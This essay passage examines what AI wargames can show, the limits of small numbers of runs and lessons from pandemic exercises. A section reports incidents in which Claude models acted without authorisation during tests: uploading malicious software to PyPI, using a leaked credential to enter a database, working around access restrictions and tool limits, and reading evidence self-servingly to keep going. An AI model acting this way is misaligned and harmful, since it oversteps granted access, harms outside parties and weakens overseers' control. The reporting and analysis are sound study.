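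The US Army War College is more cautious about what it leaves to a language model. Faculty members decide the outcome of large battles in its student games, and the model then writes the damage assessments, according to War Room, the college's online journal.

### A present model is not a future AI

Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames*, reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames. They are most concerned about games in which players can propose anything and umpires can answer with anything, which describes most exploratory games. Besides escalation, they warn of five problems:

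- **Unfaithful reasoning.** The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its move, so asking it to explain itself in the debrief can mislead everyone.
- **Implicit bias.** Patterns in its training can make it prefer some outcomes and overlook some of an adversary's options.
- **Long games.** It may lose the thread of its own strategy.
- **Sensitivity to the prompt.** Calling it a "helpful assistant" or a "skeptical critic" can change how it plays, and an organiser could use this to get a result they want.
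- **Sycophancy.** It may agree with the people it is supposed to challenge. A model that has learned to be helpful and honest may also make a poor enemy.

Matlin and colleagues add that the risks grow when AI systems act as both players and umpires, because people then have less chance to notice a mistake.

All of these warnings concern present models, and researchers can test them. Letting a present model play a future AI does not show how that future AI would behave. If today's model, playing System E, notices that the grid is fake, the organiser learns something about today's model and about the description of the grid. System E might have different training and goals, and abilities that nobody has described. A model asked to play a superintelligence may also fall back on what people have written about superintelligence, much as League and Dawson's France kept marching on Moscow.

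League and Dawson want wargamers to also study AI decision-makers, because governments will increasingly rely on them. They agree with Panda and Reddie that games played only by AI reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight a war. Both positions make sense as long as the model is playing itself. If a ministry already uses an AI adviser, a game about that ministry should include the adviser, with the same instructions it has at work. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in a CIA journal, describes games in which intelligence officers try out AI assistants to see how they might work with them in future.

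The cabinet game could use a language model in the same way, as the finance minister's adviser. System E needs different treatment. The organiser could ask a model for 20 ways System E might recognise the fake grid, have a person throw out the foolish ones, and put the rest on the facilitator's copy of the card. The players' odds and a die would then decide whether System E notices, so it would be clear that the result isn't a discovery about AI.

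## What the results can support if the assumption is wrong

Suppose the die roll goes against the cabinet, so System E notices that the grid is fake. The ministers want to stop the company using System E and find that no law lets them. That gap in the law exists whatever AI can do, and the chief lawyer can confirm it the next morning by reading the statutes. The die roll, though, is not evidence about AI.

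Findings from exploratory games all describe what particular players did when told that AI had certain abilities. A sceptic who doubts that AI will have those abilities can still learn from how the players responded. The findings give no new support for the assumption itself, because the designer wrote it into the briefing and it held in every run.

### Conclusions that need only one run

Players need to notice only once that a plan is missing, because anyone can then check whether it exists. The same is true of a conflict between two responses. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, a president could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, and that would be true even if only one group had noticed. Once a player proposes an option that nobody had listed, others can also judge it on its merits.

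Counting how many groups raised a finding can even mislead an analyst. Only one of RAND's four groups pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks. Ranking the findings by that count would put this one near the bottom, though it would matter in an ordinary cyberattack too.

Running a game a few times is a fairly good way to find ideas. If one group in four would think of a given idea, the chance that at least one of four groups mentions it is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. With ten groups it is 94%. It therefore means little if none of four groups mentions an idea. Smith and colleagues say that their list of needs is not exhaustive.

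A wargame can reveal a missing plan or capability even if its assumption about AI is wrong, but how much to spend on filling that gap depends heavily on the assumption. For example, all four groups wanted a way to strike back at the agents and did not know of one. Whether a government should pay for such a weapon depends on whether agents like these could ever exist.

To tell which findings still hold if the assumption is wrong, analysts need the players' reasons as well as their decisions. *Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?* (2024) treats wargames as thought experiments and argues that a game's validity depends less on whether the players' decisions succeed than on whether those decisions reflect how the players understood the situation. Two ministers might shut down a data centre for different reasons, one because the AI could copy itself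 and the other because the company has been lying. If the AI turns out to be unable to copy itself, only the second minister's decision still makes sense.

None of this shows how most governments would act. To show that, PolicyEd says a wargame needs players whose expertise and backgrounds match those of the real decision-makers, and enough players and repeated games to rule out results peculiar to one session. RAND's researchers are also cautious. Smith and colleagues plan to judge which policies are best only after running a scenario enough times.

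### How much 4 runs, or 43, can show

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to know who had attacked, but four runs are weak evidence that nearly any group would.

Suppose that a share *p* of similar groups would behave otherwise. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs in a row all miss those groups is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

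*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Even if 53% of all such groups would behave differently, four runs would still have a 5% chance of including none of them.

| Runs, all showing the same behaviour | Share of similar groups that could still behave otherwise |
|---|---|
| 4 | Up to 53% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 17 | Up to 16% |
| 43 | Up to 7% |
| 59 | Up to 5% |

Mixed results are even less informative. Two of RAND's four groups discussed how the public would respond, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 93% for the share of groups that would do so.

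Intelligence Rising seems to provide much stronger evidence. In its 43 games, no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, which gives an upper bound of about 7% on the share of games where this would happen. But the facilitators filled in forms for only 17 games, so the bound based on written records rather than memory is 16%.

The formula also assumes that each game is an independent test. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that these games were not, because the same three people ran them all and the players tended to be young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. The three ran 20, 19 and 15 games respectively, including some they ran together.

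A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each game had one facilitator, so that each facilitator ran about 14 games, and that the results of games with the same facilitator have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Nobody has measured this figure, so 0.2 is only an illustration. The standard correction for clustered samples then gives:

43 ÷ (1 + 13.3 × 0.2) ≈ 12

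The 43 games would give about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 7% to about 22%. Even if the same three people ran thousands more, all their games together would never give more information than 15 independent ones. Other teams would add much more by building and running their own games, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend.

Even a very low bound would apply only to similar people playing the same game. When a real cabinet waits, its rivals aren't limited to taking another turn under rules written for an afternoon's game, and running the game more times doesn't remove that difference.

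### Acting on an "if"

A government can act on a conditional finding without believing the condition. Suppose the cabinet leaves its game with two proposals. Option A is to train two more review teams, and Option B is to take over the company's data centres now, before its AI gets any faster. The invented values below compare each option with doing nothing, depending on whether an AI that does 12 weeks of research a week arrives within three years.

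| | The assumption holds | The assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A: train two more review teams | 50 | 10 |
| Option B: take over the data centres | 80 | −40 |

If the assumption has probability *p*, the average values are:

- **Option A:** 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 + 40*p*
- **Option B:** 80*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 40

A and B have the same expected value when 80*p* = 50, so B is better only if the probability is above 62.5%. At 50%, A is worth 30 and B is worth 20. If the probability is below one in three, B is worse than doing nothing. A is a no-regret option because it gains either way, but it isn't always the best one.

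The players can supply the rows of this table. They may think of an option that the officials missed, or discover that a takeover would cut off the company's customers, which is one reason for the −40. They cannot supply reliable numbers, which need work by lawyers, engineers and economists. They would also struggle to fill in the right-hand column, because nobody in the game experienced a world in which AI stayed slow. A control version of the game would help with that.

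Only forecasting can supply *p*. The forecast doesn't have to be precise, because a cabinet that thinks the probability is 20% and one that thinks it is 45% should both choose A. But somebody should make the forecast before the game, or get it from people who did not play, because spending two hours dealing with a very fast AI may make players think such an AI is more likely.

The threshold also depends heavily on the stakes. If B would prevent a catastrophe and were worth 800 instead of 80, it would be the better choice at any probability above 6.25%. This is the best argument for taking unlikely assumptions seriously, and it is close to RAND's reason for choosing a rogue AI. But a designer who can't defend a high probability can justify the same policy by assuming a worse disaster, so an outsider should check the assigned value as carefully as the forecast.

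The cabinet may be able to train the teams now and wait to take over the data centres until it sees the AI's speed approaching 12 weeks of research a week. If so, it needs a good signpost more than an exact forecast.

### What happened in late 2025 and early 2026

RAND set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 and early 2026, so we can now compare the scenario with what happened. No runaway agents spread across the world or took over its factories. In late 2025, Anthropic (2025), the maker of the Claude models, argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that would contribute significantly to a catastrophe.

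In January 2026, however, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. Anthropic didn't find the incident until August and disclosed it in September, so a check of the scenario against the public record that spring would have missed it.

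The company had already disclosed three similar incidents in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment online. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

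The UK's AI Security Institute then reported more trouble with the same model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. Because a real AI took these actions, the 21% rate is evidence of how often this model misbehaved in this test. Games about an imaginary AI, such as Intelligence Rising, could not have provided that evidence, however many were run.

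In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic thought these cases did very little harm and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. In one, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a Claude model told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, and left the name and contact fields blank.

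These events resemble RAND's story in that AI agents acted on real systems without permission, and people took a long time to find out. But they lacked most of what made the story frightening. RAND's agents spread by themselves, and nobody knew their goals. In each of the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, a single copy of Claude was pursuing its assigned task. The company found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the task and no attempts to escape oversight.

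The game may be useful even though its disaster did not happen. RAND did not estimate how likely the disaster was. If the true chance had been 2%, the disaster would probably not have happened, but some preparation could still have been worthwhile. No AI agents have seized factories, so what officials would do in that case is untested.

The resemblance is not much of a vindication either. "An AI does something unauthorised" covers so many events that a scenario writer who picks it will probably be right before long. There is a stronger case that Intelligence Rising matched events, since its accelerated timeline came closer to what happened than its designers' own forecasts did. But a good guess about the speed of AI progress doesn't show that real companies would refuse to wait.

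The incidents are more useful for examining a particular finding, that RAND's players wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether an AI-enabled attack was deliberate or an accident. In July, Anthropic explained that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. Anthropic had the full transcripts and could rerun its own models, yet it took almost six weeks to revise its account. RAND's players had one week between turns and no such access. Their request was evidently hard to meet, and a government would benefit from knowing this even if robots never revolt.

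The same approach could also show that a game's finding was wrong. If officials had checked and found that an agency could already trace such attacks within hours, the players would have been wrong about the gap, even if the rest of the story had come true.

### Pandemic games that changed little

Before 2020, several governments ran pandemic exercises, some of which matched later events far better than Robot Insurgency has. In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, as HuffPost describes it, a new flu began in China, tourists spread it, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill.

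HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists the problems that came up in the exercise. The department was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It would need more than $10 billion immediately. The country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and other countries would compete for the same supplies. States closed schools at different times, which caused confusion.

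The central assumption was wrong because Covid-19 comes from a coronavirus, not a flu virus. Most of these findings still held, since a shortage of masks does not depend on the type of virus. But many states' uncertainty about how the government would distribute its "pre-pandemic" vaccine mattered much less, because nobody had a vaccine for the new virus when it arrived. The organisers could have sorted the findings in advance by asking which ones would still hold for a different disease. Designers of AI games can do the same by removing the imagined ability and checking which findings still make sense.

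A wrong assumption can also keep players from considering an option. Exercise Cygnus, which the British government held in October 2016 with more than 950 people, began in the seventh week of a flu pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Players could find out that hospitals and care services would not cope, but because they started in week seven, they had little reason to ask whether the country could have stopped the outbreak in week one. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, one of the most striking differences between Britain and East Asia was that East Asian governments believed they could halt a virus if they had the right infrastructure.

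British officials had come close to that idea eight months earlier. Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, that grew from three hospital patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The players asked how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people during its own MERS outbreak. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the health department never assigned them to anyone. Officials completed neither the briefing paper nor the quarantine plan, so Britain risked having to make its policy during an emergency.

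People have offered several explanations for why such accurate games led to so little. In *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, Christopher Dougherty, a former Pentagon strategist, blames the way organisers run and report them. He complains that the players too often already agree and have too little connection to policymakers. He also says that organisers relax when play ends, just when they should be talking to officials, and then reduce a gripping story to bland slides. Some of the pandemic exercises also appear to have been discussions in which nobody had to make a decision and face the consequences.

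Players can resist the scenario too. Dougherty quotes the organisers of a 2019 Naval War College game about an urban disease outbreak, who saw players become argumentative and physically uncomfortable when parts of the scenario did not fit their experience. These players tended to overlook useful help, even after other experts had vouched for the scenario. Players will probably react similarly to an AI that does 12 weeks of research a week.

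The British evidence fits other explanations better. Cygnus was large and involved simulated meetings of the government's crisis committee. The actions from Alice were quite specific, but no one was responsible for carrying them out. Secrecy made matters worse, according to evidence that Peters reports in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector*. The government kept the lessons of Cygnus from local councils, even though the exercise had concluded that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. A real event can also mislead people about the next one as easily as a game can. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry says that swine flu had already lulled governments into a false sense of security in 2009 and 2010, because it turned out to be mild.

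Time was also short in America. The official in charge signed the summary of Crimson Contagion on 9 December 2019, and the report is dated January 2020. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, says that the Trump administration did little to act on many of the lessons, but nobody could have built a mask industry in a few weeks. Think Global Health argues that the exercise exposed twenty years of failure to prepare. If so, officials had received similar warnings long before, and another accurate game was unlikely to be enough to make them prepare.

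The exercise did help some of the people who took part. CNA, an American research organisation, interviewed New Mexico officials about how the exercise's lessons shaped their state's response to Covid-19. In Connecticut, many of the dozens of health officials who had played went on to lead the real response, according to Government Technology. Neither account shows how these states would have done without the exercise. But they suggest that a game may do more good through the people who remember it than through its report. That is a reason to invite the people who would be on duty in a real emergency.

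Dougherty's main remedy, telling better stories, needs care when the assumption is doubtful. A vivid account of robots attacking Los Angeles might persuade a minister to fund backup systems, but it might also convince them that such an attack will happen. Dougherty warns against overselling, though he thinks organisers should push harder when a finding is critical. For an AI game, a safer story would be about the official who looked for a shutdown plan and found none.

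The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* offers a duller and probably more useful remedy. It says governments should publish the findings of every civil emergency exercise within three months, and an action plan with specific steps within six. The inquiry makes an exception for national security, which could cover many games about AI. A government that has to keep the scenario secret could still name the person who will write the missing plan and the date it is due.
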